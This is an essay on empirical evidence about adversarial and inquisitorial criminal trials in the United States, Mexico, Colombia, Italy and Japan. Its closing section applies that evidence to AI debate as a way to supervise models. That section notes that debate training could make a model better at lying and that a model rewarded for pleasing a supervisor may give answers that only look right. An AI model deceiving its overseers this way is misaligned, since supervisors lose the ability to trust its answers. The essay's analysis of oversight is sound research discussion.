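Block and colleagues found in the laboratory that adversarial procedure works better when each side can see what the other has, but this helps only if the lawyers look. Michael Braun, Ronald Wright and Jenia Turner tested whether they do, using records from the online platforms through which prosecutors in four Texas counties shared evidence between 2018 and 2020. The platforms logged whether the defence opened the files, and many defence lawyers never did. According to the abstract reprinted by Lewis (2025) in *Lawfare*, the rate at which they opened files varied with the county, the seriousness of the charge, the type of file, and the lawyer's experience and category.

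An unopened file does not prove that a lawyer was negligent. He may have seen the evidence some other way, or the case may have ended before he needed it. Lawyers may also open the files less often when they expect no trial. But if an unopened file held the one statement that cleared the client and the lawyer never saw it elsewhere, the court never heard it, even though the prosecutor had met her duty to disclose it.

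### Convictions without a contest

About 95 per cent of felony convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea, usually after a plea bargain. Gross and colleagues describe the typical hearing as routine, with nobody presenting evidence, and few of these convictions are ever reviewed. In England and Wales, 70 to 80 per cent of defendants plead guilty, in return for smaller discounts than American prosecutors offer.

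A defender of adversarial procedure could argue that the trial still governs these cases, because both sides bargain according to what they think a jury would do. That requires both sides to predict the jury well, but lawyers' predictions lean towards their own side. It also requires defendants to weigh the offer sensibly. In experiments by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, which Lewis also summarises, students and other adults, some with criminal records, chose between a plea and a trial. Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains multiplied the odds of choosing trial by more than seven, even though the evidence against them was the same.

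Innocent people sometimes plead guilty. Of the 420 overturned convictions on record in England and Wales, 87 involved a guilty plea, and 77 of those came from the Post Office scandal.

The Netherlands has no established system of guilty pleas, so a defendant who confesses still gets a court's judgment on the evidence. But Dutch judges rarely question witnesses at the hearing, because they rely on the dossier. So the judge in Damaska's account of a continental trial, who examines each witness in person, is uncommon there too.

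## Latin America's staggered move to adversarial trials

Latin American courts once relied on written files even more heavily than Dutch courts do. After independence, the new states kept the inquisitorial procedure of the Spanish and Portuguese empires rather than follow Europe in adopting more liberal codes. *Revolution in Latin American Criminal Procedure* (Langer 2007) describes the resulting system, in which the police and an investigating judge compiled a secret written file, and the same judge could investigate, prosecute and decide the case. No jury took part, and even the verdict stage was mostly written.

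In Mexico, the prosecutor had taken over the investigating judge's work. According to *Fabricated justice* (Magaloni and Salmón, 2026), prosecutors directed the police, certified their own evidence and often presided over hearings while a court secretary took notes. Judges did not have to attend and based their rulings on the file. Many files depended on a confession, and the Supreme Court gave the police little reason to obtain one fairly. In 1961 it held that if a defendant changed his statement in front of a judge, the earlier version deserved more weight because it was more spontaneous. In 1980 it held that signs of physical mistreatment did not invalidate a confession if other evidence in the file supported it.

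Freedman's complaint that a continental file contains little more than the police's version therefore fits Mexico better than France. Because Mexico's old procedure relied on a file written by one side rather than an inquiry by a neutral official, greater accuracy after the reforms would not show that two partisans do better than the active, well-informed judge Damaska described.

The move away from written files began in the early 1990s with Argentina and Guatemala, and Langer counted 14 countries that had joined it by 2007. Under the new codes, a prosecutor investigates, one judge supervises arrests and detention, and a different judge or panel hears both sides' evidence in open court. Chile introduced its code region by region from December 2000 to 2005, leaving the capital region, with about 40 per cent of the population, until last. Colombia passed its code in 2004 and introduced it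 in four waves, on 1 January of each year from 2005 to 2008. Mexico amended its constitution in 2008 and gave the states until 2016 to comply, and many waited until 2014 or later.

### Comparing reformed districts with those still waiting

If a country changes its procedure everywhere on the same day, researchers can compare only the years before and after, and anything else that changed in those years will distort the result. A phased introduction gives them a comparison group. Suppose the share of arrested people who say the police coerced them falls from 50 to 38 per cent in one district after the reform, and from 54 to 49 per cent over the same period in a district still waiting for it. The 5-point fall in the second district is a reasonable guess at what would have happened in the first without the reform, so the reform accounts for about 7 of the 12 points. This method, which economists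 call difference-in-differences, allows the districts to start at different levels but assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the reform.

That assumption can fail if officials choose the order of the reform for reasons connected with the outcome. In Colombia, the law required them to consider caseloads, backlogs, hearing rooms and the number of trained staff, as Acosta, Mejia and Zorro Medina (2026) explain in *On the Tension Between Due Process Protection and Public Safety*. If the best-prepared districts were already improving faster, the method would wrongly attribute that difference to the reform. Chile has a similar problem, because for most of the rollout the unreformed districts included the capital, where crime may follow a different trend. Zorro Medina, Acosta and Mejía (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of the U.S. Adversarial Model in Latin American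 Crime*, therefore preferred Colombia, where each wave covered about a quarter of the population and included both towns and countryside.

The comparison also fails if something else happens in a district when the reform arrives, such as the army moving in to fight a drug cartel. People may also react before the reform starts. Colombian police attended training and mock hearings in the months before each wave, and Idrobo, Kronick and Slough (2024), in *The Effect of Oversight on the Quantity and Quality of Policing*, found that arrests started to fall one or two months early. They therefore counted the reform as starting in November instead of January. A reform can also change how officials record an outcome, which changes the statistics even if the outcome itself stays the same.

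Researchers can check for some of these problems by pretending that the reform arrived a year or two before it did. If they find an effect at the false date, the districts were already on different trends. Such checks cannot separate the effects of changes that were introduced together, and no comparison group remains once the last district has adopted the reform.

### Torture in Mexico

*Institutionalized Police Brutality* (Magaloni and Rodriguez, 2020) uses a 2016 national survey of 58,127 Mexican prisoners. Of these, 54 per cent reported at least one of the acts the paper counts as torture: being crushed with a heavy object, given electric shocks, suffocated or held under water, burned, or stabbed.

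The main comparison covered states that had introduced the reform by district or all at once, and left out those that had introduced it crime by crime. In the states covered, 56 per cent of people arrested before the reform reported torture, compared with 38 per cent of those arrested after it. Comparison with unreformed districts reduced the estimated effect to between 4 and 6 points. Much of the rest of the gap reflects a general decline in reports of torture that began in about 2012. Tests that dated the reform two, three and four years too early found no significant effect.

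The reform had its clearest effect on the ministerial police, who investigate for prosecutors. It did not reduce torture of people accused of offences linked to organised crime, who still have weaker legal protections. The authorities can hold an organised-crime suspect without charge for 40 days, and then for another 40.

Prisoners might lie about torture, but this would bias the comparison only if the reform changed how many lied. It may have led more to lie, because a claim of torture became more useful once judges could throw out a confession. In that case, the reform reduced torture by more than the estimate. The estimate could also be too large, because the survey reached only people in prison. It would have missed any suspects whom judges released because the police had tortured them, which would exaggerate the fall in torture.

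Releasing such suspects may in itself make verdicts more accurate, because torture makes a confession weak evidence. Suppose that half of suspects are guilty and that, under lawful questioning, 50 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent confess. A confession then raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 91 per cent. If torture makes 90 per cent of the guilty and 70 per cent of the innocent confess, a confession raises it to only 56 per cent. A court that treats both kinds of confession alike will convict many innocent people.

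A tortured suspect can still reveal something the police can check. A Mexican prosecutor told Magaloni and Salmón about a kidnapping in which detectives beat a suspect until he said where the victim was, and they found the victim alive. But the old courts also accepted confessions that had not led to new facts.

### Fewer confessions, more guns and drugs

Magaloni and Salmón repeated the analysis with a 2021 survey of about 60,000 prisoners, when many more people had been arrested under the new rules. The table shows their estimates.

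| Prisoners' reports | Before the reform | Estimated effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured after arrest | 58% | −8.5 points |
| Drugs or weapons used as evidence | 17% | +3.0 points |
| Judge present at trial | 41% | +33 points |
| Defence lawyer present at trial | 58% | +13 points |
| Prosecutor present at trial | 66% | +14 points |
| Convicted of drug trafficking | 22% | +2 points |

The estimated effect on torture is larger than in the 2020 study, perhaps partly because Magaloni and Salmón corrected some of the reform dates. They date the State of Mexico's reform to 2009–2011, for example, while the earlier study used 2016. Counting reformed districts as unreformed usually makes an effect look smaller.

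In one of their own checks, however, an imaginary reform dated two years before the real one seemed to reduce torture by 4 points, more than twice the standard error, though imaginary reforms dated 12 and 18 months early had almost no effect. Torture may already have been falling faster in districts that were about to reform, in which case the real effect is smaller than 8.5 points.

Magaloni and Salmón believe that the police replaced many forced confessions with planted evidence. Salmón, an anthropologist, spent 18 months with prosecutors in Mexico City, where he read 116 case files and watched 32 bookings, many of which involved planted evidence. Magaloni interviewed 115 police officers in Mexico's three largest cities. One told her, "If you don't have evidence, you plant it." Officers said they filled gaps in the paperwork because judges now released suspects over them. A prosecutor defended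 the practice by saying that most of the people framed were guilty of something else.

The interviews are strong evidence that planting happens, but the survey cannot show how much of the three-point rise is due to planting. Prisoners reported whether the prosecution had presented drugs or weapons, not whether the police had planted them. Officers who can no longer question suspects may also pursue more offences that leave physical evidence, and so find more real drugs. The fieldwork with prosecutors took place in Mexico City, which the statistical comparison excludes because the city introduced the reform crime by crime.

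Even if the police planted all the additional drugs and weapons, the three-point rise would be smaller than the fall in torture. But the two figures don't measure the same thing, since a tortured prisoner may not have confessed, and the court may have had other evidence against him. Planted evidence may also be harder for a court to detect than a forced confession, because torture can leave visible injuries, while a planted gun looks like any other gun. The reform gave defendants a better chance to challenge the evidence, but their lawyers still need some way to show that an officer is lying.

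None of these studies counts the innocent people convicted under each system, which would be the most direct evidence about accuracy. Magaloni and Rodriguez describe two prominent cases. In 2013, the Supreme Court released twelve people serving sentences for a 1997 massacre of 45 villagers in Acteal, because the prosecution had used forged evidence and coerced testimony. In 2018, a federal court ruled for four prisoners who said that investigators had tortured them over the disappearance of 43 students from the Ayotzinapa college. Both courts condemned the evidence but did not find the prisoners innocent.

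We also cannot tell from the fall in torture whether having two opposing parties helps. Mexico's reform barred confessions made without a defence lawyer present and required judges to check every arrest and attend the trial. An inquisitorial system could adopt all of these rules, and German judges already attend trials and question witnesses. Magaloni and Rodriguez attribute the improvement mainly to judges' control over police and prosecutors.

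### Fewer arrests and faster cases in Colombia

Before Colombia's reform, a prosecutor could approve an arrest made without a warrant in as little as fifteen minutes. Afterwards, the officer also had to bring the suspect before a judge, in a hearing that often lasted 45 minutes or more. Idrobo and colleagues found that arrests fell by 47 per cent, from about 900 a year per 100,000 people.

Most of the drop in arrests was for minor offences. Arrests for vandalism fell by almost 90 per cent and those for drugs by more than half, while arrests for homicide did not fall. In 2004, before the drop, the police arrested more than 17,000 people for vandalism, and courts convicted seven.

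Acosta and colleagues followed cases further, using records from prosecutors, courts and police between 2003 and 2008. The table gives their estimates of the reform's effect as percentage changes from the earlier level.

| Offence | Charged suspects held in jail before trial | Reported crimes that led to charges |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | −34% | −23% |
| Property crime | −18% | −24% |
| Drug offences | −32% | −16% |
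| Assault | −35% | −27% |

House arrest replaced some jail detention. Pre-trial detention, including house arrest, fell by 28 per cent for homicide and 13 per cent for drug offences, but hardly changed for property crime and assault. Researchers have found that pre-trial detention also fell in Chile and, for property crimes, in the Mexican municipalities that reformed early.

The time from the first charge to the indictment hearing fell from 556 days to 229, partly because the new code gave prosecutors 90 days to file the indictment. Prosecutors took a little longer to bring the first charge, 79 days instead of 66. Speed is weak evidence of accuracy, though witnesses may forget things during a long wait.

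The drop in charges is more relevant, but it is ambiguous. Prosecutors may have stopped charging people on thin evidence, which would spare some innocent suspects. They may also have given up on guilty suspects because investigations were too hard to finish within the new deadlines. For homicide, the police arrested as many people as before, but a smaller share of killings led to charges. If prosecutors simply demanded more evidence in every case, they raised the threshold for charging without getting better at telling guilty from innocent suspects.

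Idrobo and colleagues also report that convictions per arrest seem to have risen, though the court data are poor. Suppose the police used to arrest 100 people, of whom 10 were convicted, and now arrest 53, of whom 10 are convicted. The conviction rate has almost doubled, from 10 to 19 per cent. This benefits the 47 people who are no longer arrested, and it suggests that the police stopped making arrests that were unlikely to lead to conviction. But the ten convictions could be no more accurate than before.

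Acosta and colleagues found that prosecutors and courts in Colombia resolved a larger share of cases after the reform, but they did so through settlements and guilty pleas, not by trying more defendants. Settlements before any charge rose by 42 per cent in property cases and 65 per cent in assaults. Like the United States, Colombia now resolves many cases without a trial, so many of its new convictions are not evidence of how well opposing lawyers bring out the facts.

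### Crime and public trust

Acosta and colleagues estimate that violent crime rose by 15 per cent and property crime by 29 per cent after the reform, and suggest that offenders were less likely to be arrested and charged. In their 2020 version, they estimate that property crime rose by only 8 per cent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

Idrobo and colleagues think police records cannot settle the question, because the way the police registered crimes changed during these years, so they turned to other sources. Death certificates showed no effect on homicide, and victim surveys showed no rise in crime. Insurers recorded somewhat more car thefts. All three estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase. Acosta and colleagues reply that a new system for sharing data between police and prosecutors did not change the kind of information the police collected.

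Findings from other countries also conflict. *How Mexican Judicial Reform May Have Fueled Crime* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Ibarra-Caton, 2024) links the reform to fewer arrests, more homicides and declining trust in the police and prosecutors. Acosta and colleagues cite another Mexican study, by Blanco, which found that fewer people became victims of crime but people felt less safe. They also describe a study of Peru's phased reform that found small effects, which differed by offence and faded over time.

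A rise in crime would be a serious harm, but it is not evidence that verdicts became less accurate. Everyone a court convicts may be guilty even if the police catch too few offenders. Kaplow's argument does connect crime and accuracy, since more crime can lead to more investigations and so to more innocent suspects. Trust is even less closely related to accuracy, because people may lose faith in prosecutors when they see suspects go free, whether or not those suspects are guilty.

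### Mexico's later changes

Mexican police officers complained to Magaloni that the new system protected suspects and did nothing for victims. Politicians responded to similar complaints by taking back some of the discretion the reform had given judges. The 2008 amendment had written the presumption of innocence into the constitution, and judges could choose among measures from a promise to attend hearings to detention, as CMDPDH's *Impacto de la reforma penal en las medidas cautelares* (2022) explains. But the amendment also required judges to detain everyone accused of certain serious crimes, regardless of whether they were likely to flee or hurt anyone.

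In *Observaciones sobre la Prisión Preventiva Oficiosa* (2024), the UN human rights office in Mexico (ONU-DH México) called the reform as a whole the right choice but found that mandatory pretrial detention violated international human rights law. Congress had already lengthened the list of crimes requiring such detention in 2019. In November 2024, a committee of the lower house proposed another amendment to the same constitutional paragraph in the Cámara de Diputados' *Dictamen de la Comisión de Puntos Constitucionales*, and the list grew again at the end of that year.

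These changes make the reform's later effects hard to isolate. The 2019 change applied to the whole country at once, so researchers have no district without it to compare. It also came before the 2021 survey and may have affected who was in prison to answer it. Mandatory detention may produce more guilty pleas, as pre-trial detention does in the United States.

Mexico then began electing judges. Under a constitutional amendment of September 2024, voters elected the entire Supreme Court and about half of the federal judges on 1 June 2025, with a turnout of about 13 per cent. If the adversarial reform reduced torture because judges were willing to release suspects and reject confessions, its effect depends on judges making unpopular decisions. An elected judge may find it harder to free a man the police have called a kidnapper. The prisoners surveyed in 2016 and 2021 went through courts with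 appointed judges, so their answers can't show whether the fall in torture has lasted.

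## Italy and Japan before and after reform

Italy's adversarial code of criminal procedure took effect throughout the country on 24 October 1989. In Colombia and Mexico, some districts kept the old rules for a few more years, so researchers can compare them with the reformed districts. In Italy, researchers can compare the reformed courts only with the same courts in earlier years, which is weaker evidence. Comparing Italy with France over the same years would not help much, because anything unusual that happened in either country would distort the result.

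The years just before a reform can also be a poor baseline, because scandals often lead to reforms. Two members of the Camorra, a Naples crime syndicate, accused the television presenter Enzo Tortora of dealing drugs for it. Police arrested him in June 1983, a court convicted him in 1985, and an appeal court acquitted him a year later. The code had been in preparation for more than twenty years, and Orlandi (2019), in *The Italian Path to Reform*, thinks it would probably never have come into force without the fall in public trust that this case helped to cause. Judges who had watched the case might have become more careful with informers even under the old code.

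Japan's main recent reform offers a slightly better comparison. In 2009, citizens across the country began to sit beside judges in trials for serious crimes, while trials for lesser crimes continued as before. The comparison is still imperfect, because prosecutors can sometimes keep a case away from the citizens by choosing a lesser charge.

### Italy's two files

*The Frustrated Turn to Adversarial Procedure in Italy* (Illuminati, 2005) describes how trials worked under the 1930 code. An investigating judge heard the witnesses and recorded their statements in a file. The trial judge read the file and could base the verdict on it, even if the witnesses testified differently in court. Usually the court just asked them to confirm their earlier statements.

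The new code abolished the investigating judge and gave the investigation to the prosecutor. A judge at a preliminary hearing decides whether the case should go to trial. If it does, that judge prepares a second, much thinner file for the trial judge, who never sees the prosecutor's file. The thinner file contains records of things that nobody can reproduce in court, evidence that might be lost before the trial, and the defendant's previous convictions.

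Suppose that in the tavern killing, the dead man's friend told the police that the man with the knife attacked first, but testifies that he did not see how the fight began. Under the 1989 rules, the prosecutor could confront him with the earlier statement to show that he was unreliable, but the judge could not use it as evidence of who attacked first. The police officer who took the statement could not repeat it in court.

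The parties call and question the witnesses, and the judge may add evidence only if she cannot decide without it. But much of the continental system remained. Professional judges decide most cases, and six lay judges join two professionals for the most serious crimes. Courts give written reasons, and defendants have broad rights of appeal. The prosecutor must also look for evidence that helps the suspect.

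Orlandi traces the code's separation of investigation from trial to a draft from the early 1960s by the Italian jurist Francesco Carnelutti, though many foreign lawyers saw the code as an American import. Carnelutti knew little about English or American procedure and borrowed from Italian civil courts. The separation was meant to stop the judge from forming a view based on the investigation before the trial began, an effect Schünemann later found in his experiments with German case files.

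The code also gave defendants two ways to avoid a full trial. A defendant can choose an abbreviated trial, in which a judge decides the case from the prosecutor's file, and gets a third off the sentence if convicted. A defendant can also agree to a penalty without admitting guilt, though at first this was allowed only for sentences of up to two years. The reformers therefore relied on many defendants accepting a decision based on the file, so that the courts would have time to try the others without it.

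### The return of earlier statements

In 1992 Italy's Constitutional Court removed most of the barrier between the investigation and the trial. In January, it struck down the ban on police officers repeating what witnesses had told them, because other witnesses faced no such ban. One June ruling let courts use the earlier statements of an accomplice who refused to answer questions at the defendant's trial. Another let them treat a witness's earlier statement as proof of what happened if a party had used it to challenge her in court. Parliament wrote these changes into law that summer.

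Orlandi attributes the public's acceptance of this to the popularity prosecutors gained in 1992, when a huge corruption investigation began in February and the Sicilian Mafia murdered two well-known prosecutors in May and July. These events cannot explain the January ruling, which came before them. Prosecutors had already formed a committee to oppose the code, and judges had been sending challenges to the Constitutional Court. Illuminati reports that the court received far more challenges in the new code's first few years than in four decades under the fascist-era code.

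Whether the rulings made verdicts more accurate depends on why witnesses change their accounts. A witness whom the Mafia has threatened may have told the truth to the police and lied in court, so ignoring the first statement would lose good evidence. A witness whom the police pressed for an accusation may have lied to them and told the truth in court. If the witness testifies, the defence can at least ask her which account is true and why she changed her story. The defence cannot question an accomplice who stays silent in court, and he may have earned a lighter sentence by accusing someone else. The evidence against Tortora came from criminals who were cooperating with the authorities.

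The 1992 rulings restored only part of the old system. The trial judge still began without the prosecutor's file and saw earlier statements only during the trial. If Schünemann was right that the main danger lies in reading the file before trial, some of the reform's protection survived.

In 1999 Italy's Parliament amended Article 111 of the constitution to overrule the Constitutional Court. The article now requires courts to hear evidence in front of both parties and bars them from convicting someone on the statements of a person who has deliberately avoided questioning by the defence. It allows exceptions if the accused consents, if the witness cannot testify, or if someone has unlawfully interfered with the evidence. The last exception addresses much of the concern about threatened witnesses. A 2001 law amended the code of criminal procedure to match.

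### Why judges and prosecutors resisted

Illuminati blames the resistance largely on how Italian judges understood their job. They were used to knowing the whole file and searching for the truth by every lawful means, and now they had to wait for the parties to present evidence. Many thought the old procedure would have reached the same result, or a better one, in less time. Illuminati regards this as a clash of values, but it was also a disagreement about accuracy, because a judge who believes an earlier statement is true will think that a rule against using it causes mistakes.

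Orlandi adds that prosecutors took the code as a vote of no confidence in them, with some reason, since its political support came partly from anger at the Tortora case. Lupária and Gialuz (2020), in *Italian Criminal Procedure*, note that the code left judges and prosecutors in the same profession, where they can exchange jobs during their careers and often work in the same building. A trial judge might therefore have to treat a colleague of many years as one of two equal parties.

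Italian defence lawyers also kept old habits. Since 2000 they have had a clear legal right to investigate, and what they find can count as much as the prosecutor's evidence, but Illuminati wrote that few of them used this right. Investigation therefore depended mostly on the prosecution, whereas Freedman's argument that adversarial procedure produces a complete story requires both sides to investigate energetically.

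### Slow trials and the reform of 2022

Italian criminal justice remained slow under the new code. Ogg (2012), in *Italian Criminal Trials*, found trials still overly long two decades later. According to the Council of Europe, a criminal appeal in Italy took more than two years on average in the late 2010s, several times as long as in most of Europe. Lupária and Gialuz reported that almost half the people in Italian jails were still awaiting a final outcome.

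They give two reasons for the delays. Italian prosecutors must prosecute every offence for which they have enough evidence, so they cannot reduce their caseload by choosing the important cases. Defendants also often avoided the shortcuts, because a slow case might pass the time limit for punishing the offence. For example, a guilty defendant who expects a three-year sentence can take an abbreviated trial and serve two years, but his expected sentence is shorter at an ordinary trial if the case has more than a one-in-three chance of expiring. Slow courts therefore sent more cases to ordinary trial, which made the courts slower.

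By official counts, well over a third of first-instance trials in Italy ended in an acquittal or without a ruling on guilt, which suggests that many of these cases were weak or old. Some of the defendants avoided conviction only because the legal time limit expired, so the figure is not evidence that Italian judges were unusually good at recognising innocence.

Italy tried to shorten criminal proceedings with a 2021 law and a decree of October 2022. Time limits for punishing an offence now stop running after the first verdict, but an appeal normally lapses if it takes more than two years. Prosecutors must drop a case, and the preliminary judge must end it, unless the evidence supports a reasonable forecast of conviction. The government promised the European Union that it would cut the length of criminal proceedings by a quarter from the 2019 level by 2026. Meeting that target would be weak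 evidence that any particular rule worked, because the pandemic, extra court staff and several new rules all affected the courts at the same time.

The forecast test should raise the conviction rate even if trials do not change, because fewer doubtful cases will go to trial. It resembles the German rule that a court must find a conviction likely before it opens a trial. In Italy, however, a different judge makes the forecast, so the trial judge has no earlier decision of her own to defend, although she knows that a colleague expects a conviction.

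Another change lets a court that replaces a judge during a trial rely on video recordings instead of hearing the witnesses again. This saves months and once more allows a judge to decide a case from a record, though a much fuller one than a police officer's summary.

### Japan's postwar code

Japan adopted its Code of Criminal Procedure in 1948, during the American occupation. The code gave the parties the main role in presenting evidence and kept the investigation file from the trial judge, forty years before Italy did. The prosecutor sends the court only the charge, and witnesses are supposed to testify in person.

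The code also contained from the start much the same exception that the Italian court introduced in 1992. When a witness contradicts in court what she told a prosecutor, the judge may rely on the earlier statement if it seems to have been made in more trustworthy circumstances. The defence can also agree to admit written statements, and usually did. The prosecutor writes these statements, often as a first-person account that the witness or suspect signs. For decades, judges received stacks of them during the trial and read them in their offices, so Japanese trials came to depend on documents even though the judge started without a file.

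In Japan, confessions were the most important evidence. The police and prosecutors can hold a suspect for up to 23 days on each allegation before charging him, and they question him without a lawyer in the room. Defendants who deny the charge have often found it harder to get bail, which critics call "hostage justice".

### Citizens beside the judges

Since May 2009, six citizens chosen by lot have sat with three professional judges in Japanese trials for murder and other serious crimes. They decide guilt and sentence together by majority vote, and a majority against the defendant must include at least one professional judge. These cases are a small percentage of Japan's criminal trials.

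Japan's conviction rate hardly changed after the reform. The mixed panels have acquitted about one defendant in a hundred, slightly more than professional judges did for the same kinds of crime in the years before. Sentencing and pretrial detention changed more. Panels gave longer sentences for sexual offences but put more offenders on probation. Courts granted bail more often and refused more of the prosecutors' requests to detain suspects.

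It is hard to say how much of this the citizens caused. Courts also became less willing to detain people accused of crimes that the panels do not try, so part of the change had another cause. A 2005 reform had already given the defence more access to the prosecution's evidence in cases that go through a pre-trial conference, as every panel case does. Prosecutors also charged a falling share of homicide suspects, a trend that began before 2009. If prosecutors were avoiding doubtful cases because they did not trust citizens to convict, the panels may have spared some innocent suspects a trial without lowering the conviction rate.

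An early case suggests what the panels could add. In 2010 a mixed panel acquitted a man who had arrived at Narita airport with illegal stimulants hidden in chocolate tins and said he had not known about the drugs. The Tokyo High Court, made up of professional judges working mainly from the record, convicted him. In 2012 the Supreme Court restored the acquittal, and held that an appeal court must point to something unreasonable in the panel's findings before overturning them. Nobody can say which court was right about what the man knew, but the ruling gave more weight to the judges and citizens who had heard him speak.

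The panels also did more to increase live testimony than the 1948 code had. The code preferred live testimony but allowed documents under certain exceptions, and judges who were trained to work from documents used those exceptions. Six citizens who have taken a week off work cannot read thousands of pages, so prosecutors had to shorten their documents and call more witnesses. Italy changed the rules but left the same professionals to apply them. Lupária and Gialuz borrow Damaska's comparison to a new musical score, which changes little if the instruments and musicians stay the same.

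### What a conviction rate above 99 per cent means

Japanese courts convict more than 99 per cent of defendants. Critics see this as a sign that judges approve whatever prosecutors bring them. In the interview *Harsh Judgment*, Muraoka argues that Japan lacks a genuine adversarial system because the prosecution uses its power at the expense of the defence.

Aronson, in *Symposium on Making Sense of the Carlos Ghosn Case*, considers Japan's conviction rate of about 99 per cent misleading. Most Japanese defendants admit the charge but still have a trial, whereas the usual American figure counts only people who contest the case. Few American felony cases reach a jury, so counting guilty pleas as convictions brings the American rate to about 99 per cent too, if cases that prosecutors drop after charging are excluded.

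Japanese courts still acquit very few of the defendants who deny the charge. Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested one possible reason, that judges who acquit damage their careers. The courts' personnel office decides where judges work next, so Ramseyer and Rasmusen compared the careers of 321 judges who had published opinions in criminal cases. Their 1998 draft concluded that judges faced "seriously biased incentives". The published version, *Why is the Japanese Conviction Rate so High?* (2001), found that judges in the same sample who acquitted did have worse careers afterwards, but only if they had acquitted on statutory or constitutional grounds, often in politically charged cases. Judges who found that prosecutors had charged the wrong person did not have worse careers. Ramseyer and Rasmusen therefore favoured another explanation, that Japan has so few prosecutors that they bring only their strongest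 cases.

The career data show what happened to judges who acquitted, but not how many judges feared the consequences of acquitting enough to convict a defendant whose guilt they doubted. That fear could influence verdicts even if it was mistaken.

Selective charging could produce such a rate. In the earlier example of scores for the strength of evidence, innocent suspects average 0, guilty ones average 2, and courts convict anyone above about 2.15. Suppose there are 500 suspects of each kind. If prosecutors charge all of them, courts convict 220 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, a conviction rate of 23 per cent. If prosecutors charge only those who score above 2.5, courts convict everyone charged, 154 guilty people and 3 innocent ones, a conviction rate of 100 per cent. Fewer innocent people go to prison, but most of the guilty suspects never face trial. *An Innocent Man* (2015) discusses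 the view that Japan, because its prosecutors charge selectively, may convict fewer innocent people than countries whose prosecutors charge more readily.

That argument assumes that the evidence looks strong mainly because the suspect is guilty. If weeks of questioning lead some innocent people to confess, their scores will rise too. In the example, if the average for innocent suspects rises from 0 to 1, prosecutors following the same strict rule will charge 33 innocent people instead of 3, and courts will still convict everyone charged. The conviction rate is the same in both cases, so to settle the dispute we would need to know how often innocent suspects confess.

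### Hakamada and the retrial law

In June 1966 someone killed four members of a family in Shizuoka and set fire to their house. The police arrested Iwao Hakamada, a former boxer who worked at the father's miso factory. He confessed after almost three weeks of interrogation and withdrew the confession at his trial. The court rejected 44 of the 45 written confessions, kept one that a prosecutor had taken, and sentenced him to death in 1968. It also relied on bloodstained clothes that workers had found in a miso tank fourteen months after the murders. Decades later, one of the three judges said he had thought Hakamada innocent but the other two had outvoted him.

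For most of Hakamada's time on death row, his defence had not seen much of the prosecution's evidence. From about 2010, prosecutors disclosed some 600 items, including photographs in which the bloodstains on the clothes still looked red. Experiments for the defence suggested that blood would have turned dark after a year in miso. In 2014 a court ordered a retrial and released Hakamada, but the prosecutors appealed and the order became final only in 2023. On 26 September 2024 the Shizuoka District Court acquitted him. It found that investigators had fabricated the clothes and had in effect fabricated the confession by extracting it through inhumane questioning. The head of the prosecution service publicly disputed the ruling but did not appeal.

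The case shows how a weak case can look strong to a cautious prosecutor, although one example cannot show how often this happens. The court excluded 44 of the 45 confessions and then convicted on the one that remained. If those 44 were unreliable, a judge had good reason to doubt the last, which came from the same suspect during the same detention.

Japanese courts rarely grant retrials. *1,218 Retrial Applications Concluded in Five Years and 7 Orders to Reopen* (Yokota, 2026) reports Supreme Court figures for 2019 to 2023. Many of the rejected applications may have had no merit, but in 2023 courts dismissed 121 solely because they did not meet the legal grounds for a retrial, and in 115 of these they did not examine any facts. Some applicants die before the courts reach a decision. *A man was jailed for murder* (Asada and Lau, 2026) describes a retrial that a court granted to Hiromu Sakahara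 15 years after his death.

On 17 July 2026, Japan's parliament changed the retrial rules for the first time since 1948 (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Retrial System Revision Bill*, 2026). The law gives Hakamada's sister Hideko part of what she wanted. Hideko, then 93, had campaigned for a complete ban on prosecutors' appeals against retrial orders and for full disclosure of evidence (Jiji Press, *Ex-Death Row Inmate’s Sister Slams Govt Retrial Review Plan*, 2026).

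According to 日本時事新聞's *再審開始への検察官抗告、「十分な根拠」がある場合に限定 改正刑訴法が8月施行* (2026), a reform that took effect on 13 August 2026 allows prosecutors in Japan to appeal against a retrial order only if they have sufficient grounds to think a higher court should overturn it. The government must publish the prosecutors' reasons, and courts should try to decide such appeals within a year. The lower house rejected an opposition bill that would have banned all such appeals and required prosecutors to show the court a list of the evidence they hold.

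Other parts of the law will take effect by July 2027. Judges who took part in the original conviction will no longer be able to decide on a retrial, which removes the kind of commitment that Lidén and her colleagues found among Swedish judges. Courts will have to order prosecutors to hand over relevant evidence, but only where they consider it appropriate after weighing the need for disclosure and the harm it might do.

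Prosecutors will initially decide whether their own grounds for an appeal are sufficient, and judges will decide how much evidence is appropriate. Both groups learned their work under the old rules. Parliament seems to have foreseen this difficulty, because the law includes a warning to courts against defining relevant evidence too narrowly. Requests already before the courts when the new evidence rules begin will mostly stay under the old ones, where disclosure depends largely on whether a judge asks for it and a prosecutor agrees.

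## What the legal evidence implies for AI debate with biased judges

A court that reopens an old case can at least follow the evidence, but someone supervising an AI system may have to judge an answer she could not check even with all the evidence in front of her. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate for such questions. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case. A judge who could not settle the question alone, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks one side. Training rewards the winner, so the model learns to argue in whatever way wins.

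Suppose two copies of an AI debate whether a very long computer program works as its author claims. One says it does, and the other says it crashes if a customer leaves the name field blank. The judge could never have read the whole program, but she can leave the field blank and see what happens. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is false, the same training will make the AI better at lying.

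### The comparison with litigation

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares AI debate with adversarial litigation. It repeats the familiar complaints about unequal lawyers, surprise evidence and costly trials. Critics often recommend a neutral magistrate instead. Michael and colleagues reply that a neutral AI investigator would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, which debate is meant to create.

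This is a good reason not to copy inquisitorial procedure directly. A state can appoint an investigating judge who already cares, at least somewhat, about catching the right person. An AI system's aims come from its training, and a model rewarded for satisfying a supervisor may learn to give answers that merely look right. But the argument doesn't rule out neutral investigators. A developer could reward a model for correctly answering questions with known answers, and hope that it stays honest on the rest.

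Michael and colleagues also point out that two copies of one model have the same skill and information, and that a debate between machines can run much longer than a trial at little expense. But they describe earlier experiments in which dishonest human debaters built long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, and neither side could confidently identify the faulty step. More rounds might not help a judge much in such cases.

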